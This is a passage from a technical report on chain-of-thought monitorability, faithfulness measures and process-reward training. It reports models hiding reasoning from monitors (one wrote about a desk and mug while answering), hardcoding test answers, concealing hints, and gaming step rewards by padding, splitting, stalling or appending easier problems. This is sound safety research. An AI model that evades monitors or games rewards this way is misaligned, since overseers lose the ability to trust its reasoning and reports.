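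- In process tests, the task has only a few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of certain theorems. The monitor has to work out which one the model used.
- In outcome-property tests, researchers can reliably measure some property of the result, such as whether a program cheats its tests. The monitor has to predict that property.

OpenAI scores the monitor with g-mean², which *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines as the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it correctly clears. If a monitor flags 90% of the programs that cheat and clears 80% of those that don't, it scores 0.72. A monitor that flags every program scores zero because it clears none.

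Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. This fits the argument about hard tasks, but a simpler explanation is that a longer text gives the monitor more chances to find a clue, even if no single step is more faithful.

OpenAI also found that a small model reasoning for longer could roughly match a large model reasoning briefly, while being easier to monitor. The small model needed more computation, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. Developers can also get more information from a finished chain of thought by asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it used the hint. The model's new reasoning about that question gave monitors more information than its reply alone.

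Two large reinforcement learning runs did not noticeably reduce monitorability, though OpenAI cautioned that this might change at greater scale. Monitorability also varied between tests and was very low on Scruples, which checks whether a monitor can detect reasoning about pleasing the user.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* reported results from an updated set of these tests. Astra's chains of thought were less monitorable than those of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. Astra also tended to write shorter chains, and more of them were empty or nearly empty. The gap in monitorability narrowed among longer chains, except in two tests. In one of them, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers to health questions while its reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, the same pattern found in the hint experiments.

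The argument about hard tasks is also weaker for Astra, which can do far more than earlier models without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites UK AI Security Institute tests suggesting that the length of task a model can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. Astra may not need to write out its working on problems where older models had to.

Astra is also better at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought. OpenAI gave models instructions about their chains of thought, such as to avoid certain words or use only lowercase letters. In chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. In one example, OpenAI asked Astra which official people had called the "masked man on the white horse" and told it to think about anything else. Astra wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk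 and a ceramic mug, and still answered correctly.

That question tested recall, which nobody would expect to require written reasoning. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide its reasoning on a hard problem inside unrelated text, and thinks its ability to evade monitors may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. The argument therefore still applies to the hardest tasks, but as models improve, fewer tasks are hard enough for it to apply.

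### How far the measures agree

Researchers get different results even when they apply the same test to the same text. In a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young compared three ways of grading the 10,276 switched answers. A keyword search found that 74.4% of the chains acknowledged the hint. When a panel of three language models checked the chains that the search had missed, the figure rose to 82.6%. Claude Sonnet 4, reading every chain, put it at 69.7%. The table compares the last two methods:

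| Model | Keywords, then panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% | 89.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 94.7% | 84.9% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% | 81.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 96.0% | 75.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 91.2% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B | 75.1% | 62.8% |
| Nemotron-Nano-9B | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 80.2% | 56.9% |
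| QwQ-32B | 66.5% | 56.3% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% | 39.7% |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first for faithfulness by one grading method and seventh by the other, so the choice of method changes which model looks most faithful. OLMo-3.1-32B moves from ninth to third. *Lie to Me* describes the rankings as stable across the two methods, which is hard to reconcile with these changes.

Much of the disagreement is about what should count as a pass. The keyword search accepted any mention of the hint, whereas Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on it. Suppose a model writes that the professor favours C, says it will work the problem out for itself, and then arrives at C. A reasonable grader could pass or fail this chain, because it mentions the hint but denies relying on it. For the professor hint, 883 chains passed only with the keyword-and-panel method and 2 passed only with Claude. Agreement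 was barely better than chance, with a kappa of 0.06, compared with 0.42 for the hint about the automatic grader.

The definition doesn't explain everything, however. When the hint was in the question's tags, Claude passed 297 chains that the other method had failed, although the panel had the same grading instructions as Claude. Young had no human labels to show which was right. The keyword figure of 74.4% is also doubtful, because the paper's breakdown by hint type averages about 82%.

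Measurements of a model's internal state can also depend on labels. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* reports on a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 75% after the researchers corrected the labels.

Two tests can also disagree without either being wrong. A model might mention every planted hint but ignore edits to its reasoning because it already knows the answer. Another might follow every edited step but fail to mention the hint that prompted its first step. Davies and Bearman therefore want developers to publish results from a set of tests covering each kind of failure, before and after the later stages of training. They found that no leading developer does so. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish some measure of faithfulness but test it differently, and Google DeepMind's safety reports do not cover it systematically.

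## What a step label teaches when the answer does not depend on the step

Step labels can improve a model's reasoning text without improving its answers. The argument for this has three premises:

1. A step label grades text.
2. Some of the text that a model writes does not affect its answer.
3. Training on step labels makes well-graded text more likely.

If all three hold, rewarding good steps can improve the text without changing the computation that produces the answer. The table applies this argument to the class-average problem, where the scores add up to 2,520 and the answer is 84.

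| | The answer depends on the step | The answer does not depend on the step |
|---|---|---|
| Valid step: "The total is 2,520" | The grader sees a correct line and passes it. Training reinforces the line and the calculation that uses it. | The grader sees the same correct line and passes it. Training reinforces writing the line, but not the way the model gets its answer. |
| Invalid step: "The total is 2,500" | The grader sees an error and fails it. Training makes the wrong total less likely, and with it the wrong answer. | The grader sees the same error and fails it. Training cleans up the line, and the answer stays as it was, right or wrong. |

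The text is identical in both columns, so a grader who only reads it gives the same label in both. Labels from rollouts are a partial exception. If the answer doesn't depend on a step, the model succeeds about as often after the step as before it, so the step gets no credit when the label measures the change in success rate.

The argument applies only to training. When a PRM only ranks finished solutions, its scores are useful as long as solutions with sound text tend to have right answers.

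DeepMind's 2022 study fits this pattern, since the kind of supervision changed the reasoning much more than the final answers. But the study can't show whether either model's answers depended on its steps. Researchers can test that more directly by training models on reasoning that is known to be wrong.

### Models trained on the wrong traces

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained small models from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid. Before giving a path, each model wrote a trace of A*, a standard search algorithm. The trace recorded which squares the search added to its list to explore and which it had finished exploring. A program replayed the trace and rejected it at the first illegal operation, which amounts to an exact validity label.

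The researchers trained some models on correct traces and others on shuffled traces, in which each maze kept its own correct path but came with the search of an unrelated maze. They trained each model on 500,000 mazes, then tested it on new mazes of the same kind and on caves generated by a random walk.

| Training mazes | Training traces | Correct paths, same kind of maze | Correct paths with a valid trace | Correct paths, caves |
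|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | None | 10.0% | n/a | 0.1% |
| Without loops | Correct | 79.9% | 97.7% | 0.0% |
| Without loops | Swapped | 83.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| With loops | Correct | 56.2% | 81.1% | 62.1% |
| With loops | Swapped | 89.1% | 0% | 95.4% |

A step grader would have rejected every trace from the models trained on swapped traces, although those models found more correct paths. The traces still helped, since the model that wrote none solved only 10% of the mazes. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that a trace can help without being valid, which is narrower than the second premise. Valmeekam and colleagues suspect that a consistent form matters more than correct content, because accuracy dipped when they swapped only some of the traces.

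Valid traces also did not always determine the answer. In 8.2% of responses from the model trained on correct traces of mazes without loops, every step of the search was legal, so a grader would pass every one, but the model then gave a different path from the one the search had found.

Valmeekam and colleagues next used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths. For the model trained on correct traces of mazes with loops, accuracy rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct paths with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. For mazes without loops, accuracy rose to 89.6% and trace validity stayed near 98%. In mathematics, *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (Samineni, Kalwar and Kambhampati, 2025) found that reinforcement learning on answers reduced errors in individual steps without necessarily making the whole argument valid.

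The maze models had about 380 million parameters and no training in ordinary language, and they imitated a single algorithm. The results look different for Qwen3-8B, a general language model that Valmeekam and colleagues fine-tuned on 50,000 mazes. They call its results largely consistent with the others, but correct traces did better than swapped ones on all five kinds of maze. On mazes with long corridors, the model solved 99.3% when trained on correct traces, 76.6% with swapped traces and 78.2% with only the paths, so irrelevant traces gave it no advantage there.

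In a companion study, *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, some of the same researchers (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) fine-tuned language models to answer ordinary questions about a passage, with traces that named the type of question and the relevant fact. They made one set of traces correct and another wrong, but kept the final answer correct in both.

| Questions | Model | No trace | Correct traces | Wrong traces |
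|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping dates | Qwen3-1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Overlapping dates | Llama-3.2-1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Overlapping dates | Llama-3.1-8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Web searches | Qwen3-1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Web searches | Llama-3.2-1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Simple reasoning | Qwen3-1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |
| Simple reasoning | Llama-3.2-1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |

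Training on correct traces worked better than training on wrong ones in four of the seven comparisons, and training without a trace worked best in three. Models may also have learned more from the wrong traces than the researchers intended. On the date questions, the Qwen model trained on wrong traces still named the relevant fact 57% of the time.

In both studies the training data had correct final answers, and that seems to matter. *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models* (2026) describes a model first trained on varied reasoning with wrong final answers. After reinforcement learning, it scored lower on all six benchmarks than a model trained with reinforcement learning alone.

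### A mismatch that can pass with more training

A mismatch between trace and answer may be a stage in learning. Pengmei, Mavromatis and colleagues (2025), in *The Kinetics of Reasoning*, trained small models from scratch on invented facts about 1,000 entities. In a comparison task, for example, the model might have to write down three people's heights and then name the tallest. The researchers tracked what they call the unfaithfulness gap:

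gap = share of answers that are correct − share of solutions in which both the answer and the trace are correct

The gap is the share of solutions with a right answer and a wrong trace. On comparison and sorting tasks, it was near zero early in training, when the models got both wrong. It widened as they began to give right answers without right traces, then closed. On harder tasks, it grew larger and took longer to close. A developer who measures the gap midway through training may pay for step labels to fix a problem that more training would have fixed anyway.

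A closed gap shows that the trace and answer agree, but the answer may still not depend on the trace, even when the trace is valid. Pengmei and colleagues also looked for the internal signals that the answers depended on. In models that wrote traces for comparison and sorting, they found no clear link between particular words and the answer.

On another task, the model had to find the one entity that met two conditions. It wrote the correct intermediate steps for 93% of new cases but gave the right answer in only 1%, because it could not identify the entity that appeared in both lists of candidates. Labels on the lists would have marked nearly all of this work as correct.

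### When later steps use earlier ones

The best counterargument is that models often do compute later steps from earlier text. Pengmei and colleagues' composition task requires a series of lookups, such as finding Alice's employer, then the employer's city, then the city's country. The model got 0% on new two-step cases without a trace and 100% with one. The internal analysis showed that, with a trace, the answer depended on the series of lookups.

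If such a model writes the wrong city, it will look up the wrong country. A label that corrects the city also corrects the answer, because the model takes the city from its own text. The second premise is false for steps like this, which fits the earlier evidence that models follow their written reasoning more closely on hard tasks. So step labels should help most on problems that are hard for the model, and least on those it could answer immediately.

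However, difficulty alone doesn't guarantee a valid trace. Valmeekam and colleagues trained a model on mazes whose searches took between 1,000 and 3,500 tokens. On new mazes in that range, 87.9% of its correct paths had a valid trace. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, the model solved only 16.2%, and 51.8% of those correct paths had a valid trace. These mazes were harder and also outside the training range, so the experiment doesn't show how much each difference contributed to the drop in valid traces.

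### Keeping rewards off the chain of thought

Rewarding reasoning for looking acceptable can make it less informative about what the model does. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, therefore recommends that, all else equal, developers not train chains of thought to "look nice". It also recommends that, where appropriate, they train the reasoning only to improve outputs and actions. The Forum declines to recommend publishing internal reasoning, because publication would give developers a reason to tidy it up.

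OpenAI also favors leaving the reasoning ungraded because training on results effectively selects for chains of thought that help the model reach a high-scoring answer. Monitoring relies on the answer depending on the reasoning in this way.

Developers have found this policy hard to keep. In *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, OpenAI acknowledged accidentally grading some models' chains of thought during reinforcement learning. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure, and it still aims to avoid such grading. In Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, an outside reviewer concluded that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused them. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly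 accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, Anthropic made a similar mistake in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, at least its second such incident.

A developer who follows the policy gives up most of the training benefits of process labels. The developer can no longer use step scores on the chain of thought to spare a correct line in a failed solution from penalty, distinguish one failed attempt from another or penalise a right answer with bad reasoning. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that process supervision might improve safety but may require training the chain of thought, and that future research could favour it even if it reduces monitorability somewhat. Developers can still label tool calls, which are actions, and proofs that the model submits as its answer. They can also use step scores to rank or audit finished work.

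### Rewarding text that predicts the answer

Reasoning can become less informative even when it isn't graded. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained models in three environments with a known loophole in the reward. In two of them, a monitor that read the chain of thought became much less accurate even though only the task result earned reward.

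They propose a reward for the link between reasoning and output. It uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a prompt x, the model writes 16 solutions, each with a chain of thought z and an output o. The score for solution i is

Î_i = log p(o_i | z_i, x) − log[(1/16) Σ_k p(o_i | z_k, x)].

The first term is high if the model's own reasoning makes its output likely. The second subtracts the average likelihood of the same output across all 16 chains of thought. If a chain gives the answer 84 a probability of 0.9 and the average is 0.3, the score is log(0.9 ÷ 0.3), or about 1.1. If all 16 chains give 84 a probability of 0.9, the score is zero, because the answer is equally likely whichever chain the model wrote. Anwar and colleagues divide the score by the output's length, scale and cap it, and add it to the task reward.

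A high score does not guarantee that a monitor will learn what it needs. If Y is the property of interest, such as whether a program cheats its tests, and is a function of the prompt and output, then

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

The reward increases the left side, but the monitor needs the first term on the right. A chain of thought might predict a program's variable names, which raises only the last term. The score also doesn't measure whether the steps are valid, since a chain that states the answer outright makes the answer predictable even if every earlier step is wrong.

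For the main tests, Anwar and colleagues used Qwen models with about 7 billion parameters. The tasks were Python programming, hard mathematics and translating theorems into Lean. A language model then rated the reasoning from 0 to 4 for coverage, meaning how completely it accounted for the answer:

| Reward | Programming | Mathematics | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task result | 0.81 | 2.13 | 0.98 |
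| Task result and approval by a monitor | 1.67 | 3.27 | 0.97 |
| Both, plus mutual information | 2.60 | 3.33 | 2.47 |

Legibility scores were at least 3.9 out of 4 in every case, so they did not reveal these differences. With the added reward, the monitor stayed about as accurate in programming and mathematics as it did under a comparison method that used the true labels. The programming model unlearned the loophole, and the mathematics model never started using it. In Lean, the model still used the loophole, though less often, and the monitor kept less of its accuracy.

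Anwar and colleagues also checked whether a model would inflate the score by repeating its answer in the chain of thought. They trained GPT-OSS-120B on graduate-level science questions across runs with different prompts. Under an ordinary prompt, 3.8% of chains had at least two copies of the answer. This rose to 55.1% when the prompt said that the grader rewarded predictable answers, and to 26.0% when it explained the formula and its weaknesses. The estimated mutual information rose only from 0.051 to 0.064 and 0.058 respectively, because repeating an answer adds little to the score if the other chains also lead to it.

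The mutual-information reward may lower accuracy, though not under every prompt. Under the ordinary prompt, the model scored 81.6% with this reward and 91.4% with the task reward alone. Under the two prompts that described the grader, it scored 90.0% and 91.3% with the mutual-information reward.

### Routing the answer through the text

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, leave the reward alone and change how the model learns from it. They want information to pass from the prompt to the chain of thought and from there to the answer, without a shortcut from prompt to answer. They set three conditions:

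- The chain of thought C is sufficient if it leaves little uncertainty about the answer A, so H(A | C) is low. A reader could get 84 from the reasoning alone.
- It is complete if the prompt P adds almost nothing once the reader has the chain, so I(P; A | C) ≈ 0. A hint that changed the answer but never appears in the reasoning breaks this condition.
- It is necessary if changing the chain changes the answer.

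The model writes solutions and receives rewards as usual. Jia and colleagues then use one of four methods to change how the training program updates the model. An update mask stops the answer from drawing directly on the prompt during the update. A gradient mask leaves the calculation of the answer unchanged but blocks the learning signal along the direct connections between answer and prompt. CoT Gradient lets only the chain of thought contribute directly to changes in the model's weights. FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt and trains the model to handle the disturbance.

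They first tested the four methods on arithmetic problems with a professor's guess in the prompt, which was correct 75% of the time. A model can score about 75% by copying the guess, and with ordinary reinforcement learning the model increasingly did so without mentioning it. All four methods made the model mention the guess much more often. CoT Gradient also made the model clearly more accurate when the guess was wrong, so it removed some of the copying as well as revealing it.

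In a program-repair task, the model could pass the visible tests by hardcoding their answers. With every method, it ended up passing nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. CoT Gradient, the update mask and FACT made it much more likely to show the hardcoding in its chain of thought, but the gradient mask did not.

The last test used a 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics without hints. When Jia and colleagues later added wrong hints, the model trained with CoT Gradient followed them about as often as an ordinarily trained one. But when it followed a hint, its reasoning reflected the hint about 90% of the time, whereas the ordinary model's rate fell during training. Both models were equally accurate without hints. The two masks required too much computation to test at this scale.

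Once a shortcut appears in the text, a step grader can mark it as a fault. Jia and colleagues used no step labels, so their experiments don't show whether training on such labels would remove the shortcut or only the mention of it. A developer who tried that training would be rewarding the chain of thought, which the industry's policy advises against.

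## How step rewards lead to padding, splitting and stalling

A process reward model scores each step separately, but reinforcement learning needs a reward for a whole solution, or for everything from a given step onwards. Developers must therefore combine the scores, and the rule they choose determines whether a policy gets more reward for writing many steps or few. In the "average" row of the table, a correct step scores 1 and an error scores 0.

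| Rule | Shorter solution | Longer solution | What raises the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 3 steps at 0.9: 2.7 | 10 steps at 0.9: 9.0 | More steps |
| Average | 1 error in 4 steps: 0.75 | 1 error in 10 steps: 0.90 | More correct steps around an error |
| Product | 10 steps at 0.98: 0.82 | 30 steps at 0.98: 0.55 | Fewer steps |
| Minimum | 4 steps, lowest 0.4: 0.4 | 10 steps, lowest 0.4: 0.4 | A better weakest step |

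If the reward is the sum of the step scores, any step with a positive score adds to it, even one that only restates the question. If the reward is the average, extra steps don't raise it for a perfect solution, but a policy can reduce the effect of a mistake by adding high-scoring steps. A product falls with every step the PRM is less than certain about. A minimum changes only if an added step scores lower than all the others.

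A policy can also change the number of steps by dividing the same work differently. In the class-average problem, it could write 1,600 + 720 + 200 = 2,520 as one step or spread it over three. If every step scores 0.9, using three steps instead of one raises the sum of the scores from 0.9 to 2.7, lowers their product from 0.9 to 0.73 and leaves their average and minimum unchanged.

The method of combining step scores matters little for ranking finished solutions. Lightman and colleagues got nearly the same accuracy by multiplying the scores as by taking the lowest one. But during training, the model adapts to whichever method is used.

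### Sums and repetition

In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics with a reward that included the sum of its step scores. A correct final answer earned 5 points, and each step earned its PRM score, up to 1 point. Six steps scoring 0.9 each therefore earned 5.4 points, more than a correct answer.

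The model's solutions filled up with short, empty steps. One problem asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The solution opened with steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Solve", which contained no mathematics but scored between 0.93 and 0.98. Later steps were a single word or an emoji, and the PRM correctly gave them low scores, between 0.12 and 0.20. But the reward was the sum of the step scores, so even these steps increased it, and the solution earned 146.42 points in total.

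The labels used to train the PRM probably contributed to the padding. Gao and colleagues used hard Monte Carlo labels, which pass a step if any rollout from it reaches the correct answer. A step that adds nothing seldom stops a model from solving the problem, so it usually passes.

Subtracting a fixed penalty for each step doesn't prevent padding when the added steps score above the penalty. A step that scores 0.9 with a penalty of 0.3 still adds 0.6 to the total reward. Gao and colleagues tested this by padding correct solutions with nonsense or repeated steps and comparing the rewards. With a fixed penalty, the padded solutions still received higher rewards than the originals. Dividing the reward by length also failed when they repeated the last sentence enough times.

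They proposed two other changes. Clipping subtracts a threshold η from each score and sets anything above zero to zero:

clipped reward = min(score − η, 0)

If η is 0.8, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0 and a step that scores 0.3 gets −0.5. The policy therefore gains no step reward by adding good steps, and it still loses reward for bad ones.

The other change, differencing, rewards each step with its score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last gets nothing because the check of the final answer already covers it. If four steps score 0.9, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.6, their rewards are 0.2, −0.1, 0.8 and 0. These add up to 0.9, the first step's score, because the scores in between cancel. The rewards from the second step onwards add up to 0.7, the second step's score, so training still gets separate information about each step.

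| Reward | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.9% |
| Final answer only | 30.6% |
| Final answer plus summed step scores, after one pass through the data | 11.2% |
| Final answer plus clipped scores | 30.3% |
| Final answer plus differenced scores | 30.7% |
| Final answer plus both changes | 31.4% |

The main benefit of clipping and differencing was to stop the step scores from doing harm. They prevented the collapse, but even together they beat the plain answer check by less than a point.

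### What the minimum fixes

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng and colleagues found the same failure in later models. Training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on summed step scores collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5% before training. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems did not prevent this.

The policy learned to describe an approach without carrying it out. In one solution from training, the first three steps set out an approach and the other six carried it out, with mistakes. The PRM gave the planning steps high scores and the faulty steps low ones. Because the step rewards were summed, the update made the planning more likely and the faulty steps less likely, so the policy could raise its reward by stopping after the plan.

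With the minimum, the reward from step t onwards is the lowest score in the solution if the worst step is still to come, and zero if it has passed. All the steps up to the worst one therefore share the blame for it, and those after it get neither credit nor blame. To fit this into ordinary training code, which adds rewards up, Cheng and colleagues first reweight the scores:

r*_i = r_i × exp(−r_i ÷ T) ÷ Σ_j exp(−r_j ÷ T)

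They set T to 0.1, which gives nearly all the weight to the lowest score. Step scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.8 add up to 1.9, but after reweighting they add up to about 0.20. Adding ten more steps that each score 0.9 raises the plain sum to 10.9 but the reweighted sum only to 0.21.

Training on the minimum stayed stable for more than 200 updates and matched the accuracy of answer-only training in about 30% as many updates. But the policy still learned to exploit the number of steps in two ways.

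One incentive to merge steps came from the baseline, the typical reward that a training program subtracts to see whether a solution did better or worse than others. In one version, Cheng and colleagues subtracted the other solutions' average reward per step once for every step. If that average is 0.05 and a solution's reweighted total is 0.2, the solution gets 0.15 when written as one step but −0.3 when written as ten. The policy learned to put everything into a single step, which left the PRM no separate steps to grade. A baseline that doesn't depend on the number of steps removed this incentive.

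The other problem appeared at about update 270, when the PRM supplied the only reward. The policy began to answer problems with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM processes text from left to right, so its score for a step can't depend on whether more steps follow, and a polite phrase contains no mathematical error. Using the minimum step reward doesn't prevent this, because a solution without any mathematics has no low-scoring step.

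Cheng and colleagues concluded that reward hacking is inevitable when a PRM is the only source of reward. Checking answers on a tenth of the problems prevented it and produced the 53.3% average mentioned earlier, five points above answer-only training. Nine-tenths of that lead comes from one test, AMC 2023, which has only 40 questions. The leads on two other base models, 3.8 and 2.7 points, are probably a better guide to the size of the benefit.

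Checking the final answer does not stop padding either, because a padded solution can still be correct. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, the policy started to produce long, highly repetitive solutions that ended in correct answers and so passed the check. Training collapsed within five updates. The researchers tried withholding reward from solutions that a repetition detector flagged, but the policy learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

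### Averages, step counts and a single verdict

Rahman and colleagues compared several rewards using one grader, which they had trained without known answers. The grader wrote an assessment of each step and then a verdict on the whole solution. The policy was a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that marked its steps with tags. The accuracy figures are averages over MATH-500 and two years of AIME.

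In the table, y is the grader's verdict (1 or 0), k is the number of steps it passed and n is the total number of steps. A is an advantage, the reward relative to the other attempts at the same problem.

| Reward | Formula | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Known answers only | 1 if the answer matches | 38% |
| Verdict | y | 41.13% |
| Verdict and step average | 0.6 × y + 0.4 × k ÷ n | Worst of the four grader rewards |
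| Verdict and count-normalised steps | 0.8 × A_verdict + 0.2 × A_steps | 41.19% |
| Selective | A_verdict where the step label agrees with it, otherwise 0 | 44.0% |

The step average led to splitting. A failed solution with one error in four steps earns 0.4 × 0.75, or 0.30, while one with one error in ten steps earns 0.36. GRPO divides by the spread of rewards within the group, so if every attempt fails, the gap between 0.30 and 0.36 can move the policy as much as a gap between 0 and 1.

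Rahman and colleagues show two solutions to a problem that asks for the sum of all number bases above 9 in which 17 divides 97. The policy solved it in 19 steps at update 80 but took 39 steps to reach the same answer, 70, at update 270. The earlier solution converted 17 from base b in one line, while the later one used three lines to name the number, write 1 · b + 7 and simplify that to b + 7. The longer solution also lists 14 among the divisors greater than 16 and then discards it. If the grader had marked that line wrong, the reward would have fallen by only about 0.01.

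Count-normalised steps had the opposite effect, leading the policy to collapse its solutions into one step. Each step earns +1 or −1 divided by the number of steps in its solution, and the program then compares each step's reward with the average for all steps across the solutions. If one correct solution is written as a single step and another as ten, the single step earns 1 and each of the ten earns 0.1. The average over the eleven steps is 0.18, which puts the single step far above average and each of the ten below it. After scaling, the step part of the advantage at the start of the solution is +3.2 for the one-step solution and −3.2 for the ten-step one, though both are entirely correct.

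The selective reward keeps the advantage of a correct step in a successful solution and of a wrong step in a failed one, and sets the rest to zero. A correct step is therefore not penalized when the solution fails. This reward scored highest, but without an added penalty on steps it also produced longer and longer solutions. The grader missed more errors as solutions grew, so it passed nearly every step and left little to select. Rahman and colleagues do not define the penalty, so it is hard to know how much it contributed to the 44.0%.

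The plain verdict beat answer-only training by about three points and gave the policy no step count to exploit, but the policy still learned to pad in another way. After failing a problem, it would append an unrelated one that it could solve. The grader judged the appended problem and gave full marks, and accuracy on real tests fell almost to zero. The researchers stopped this by requiring exactly one final answer with nothing after it.

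The size of these gains is uncertain because AIME has only 30 questions a year. With one attempt per question, the verdict-trained model solved one more question than the answer-trained model on each year's test. Averaged over 16 attempts, its lead was larger, at 26.7% to 22.7% for 2024 and 22.7% to 15.8% for 2025.

### Agents that never finish

An agent's equivalent of padding is to keep doing work that looks useful without delivering a result. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The model had to choose shots, order them, trim them and, in the last and longest task, add sound and transitions.

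One Gemini model scored individual turns. A program, a different Gemini model or both scored the finished work, depending on the task. The advantage of a turn was

A = A_outcome + λ × A_process.

The process term compares each turn with the same-numbered turn in other attempts at the task, and λ sets the term's weight. With λ fixed at 0.5, the process reward was still rising when training ended at update 50, but the outcome reward had been falling since about update 30. Zhao and colleagues then trained the model again, holding λ at 0.5 until update 20 and reducing it to zero by update 30.

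| | Outcome only | λ fixed | λ reduced to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score, all tasks | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |
| Score, sound and transitions | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| Turns per attempt | 45 | 82 | 57 |
| Tool calls per attempt | 52 | 166 | 100 |
| Attempts that ran out of budget | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters of reasoning per turn | 618 | 761 | 1,035 |

With a fixed weight on the process term, the agent kept calling tools to gather evidence and often ran out of budget before it committed to a result. Summing rewards over more turns cannot be the cause, because the process term averages zero at each turn number, so extra turns alone add no reward on average. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the agent overused behaviour that the turn judge scored highly, such as inspecting the footage. Each inspection may well be sensible on its own, even if too many leave no time to edit.

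The process reward still helped early on. Most of the benefit came on the sound and transitions task, where the untrained model's attempts mixed good and bad turns. The judge rated 17% of those turns positive and 36% negative, whereas a single outcome score gives every turn in an attempt the same credit. The turn scores made little difference on the three shorter tasks, where the reduced-weight version averaged 0.568 and outcome-only training averaged 0.559.

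Zhao and colleagues chose when to reduce the weight after seeing where the first run went wrong. They could see this because they had a separate outcome score to compare with the process reward. On a task without an outcome score, the rising process reward would have looked like progress.

### Tying step rewards to the outcome

Another remedy is to define step scores so that their sum means something. *Linking Process to Outcome* calls its version conditional reward modelling. The PRM estimates h_t, the probability that step t is the first to go wrong, given that all the earlier steps were right. The reward for the step is

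r_t = log(1 − h_t).

The reward for step t is log(1 − h_t), where h_t is the estimated chance that the step goes wrong. This is never positive, so padding cannot increase the total reward. The training program adds up the step rewards as usual, and the total is the logarithm of the solution's estimated probability of reaching the right answer, (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_T). For example, a step with a 2% chance of going wrong has a reward of about −0.02. Ten such steps total about −0.20, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.82.

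The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with several rewards and tested it on six sets of mathematics problems. With an ordinary PRM, the reward climbed quickly while the solutions became long and almost entirely repetitive, and accuracy fell. With conditional rewards, training stayed stable. The average accuracy over the six tests was:

| Reward | Without checking answers | With answer checks added |
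|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 36.9% | n/a |
| Minimum rule | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| Conditional rewards | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Answer checks alone | n/a | 43.7% |

Some of these gaps are partly noise. On AIME 2024, adding answer checks to the conditional rewards lowered accuracy from 43.3% to 33.3%, a difference of three questions. Conditional rewards also favour solutions with fewer steps, as the product does. Unless the PRM detects when a solution leaves out necessary work, the policy will gain by skipping that work.

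In *Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a stronger language model finds the first mistake in each failed solution instead of scoring every step. The training program then treats the text before and after that mistake differently. The credit for the correct beginning depends on a setting, λ, which is unrelated to the λ in the video study.

The class-average example from the start of the report, where two of eight attempts succeed, shows the effect. The table gives the advantage of each part, assuming all solutions are equally long and each failed one goes wrong halfway through.

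| Text | Ordinary GRPO | Cliff, λ = 0 | Cliff, λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful solutions | +1.73 | +1.52 | +0.87 |
| Failed solutions, before the mistake | −0.58 | −0.22 | +0.87 |
| Failed solutions, from the mistake on | −0.58 | −0.79 | −1.44 |

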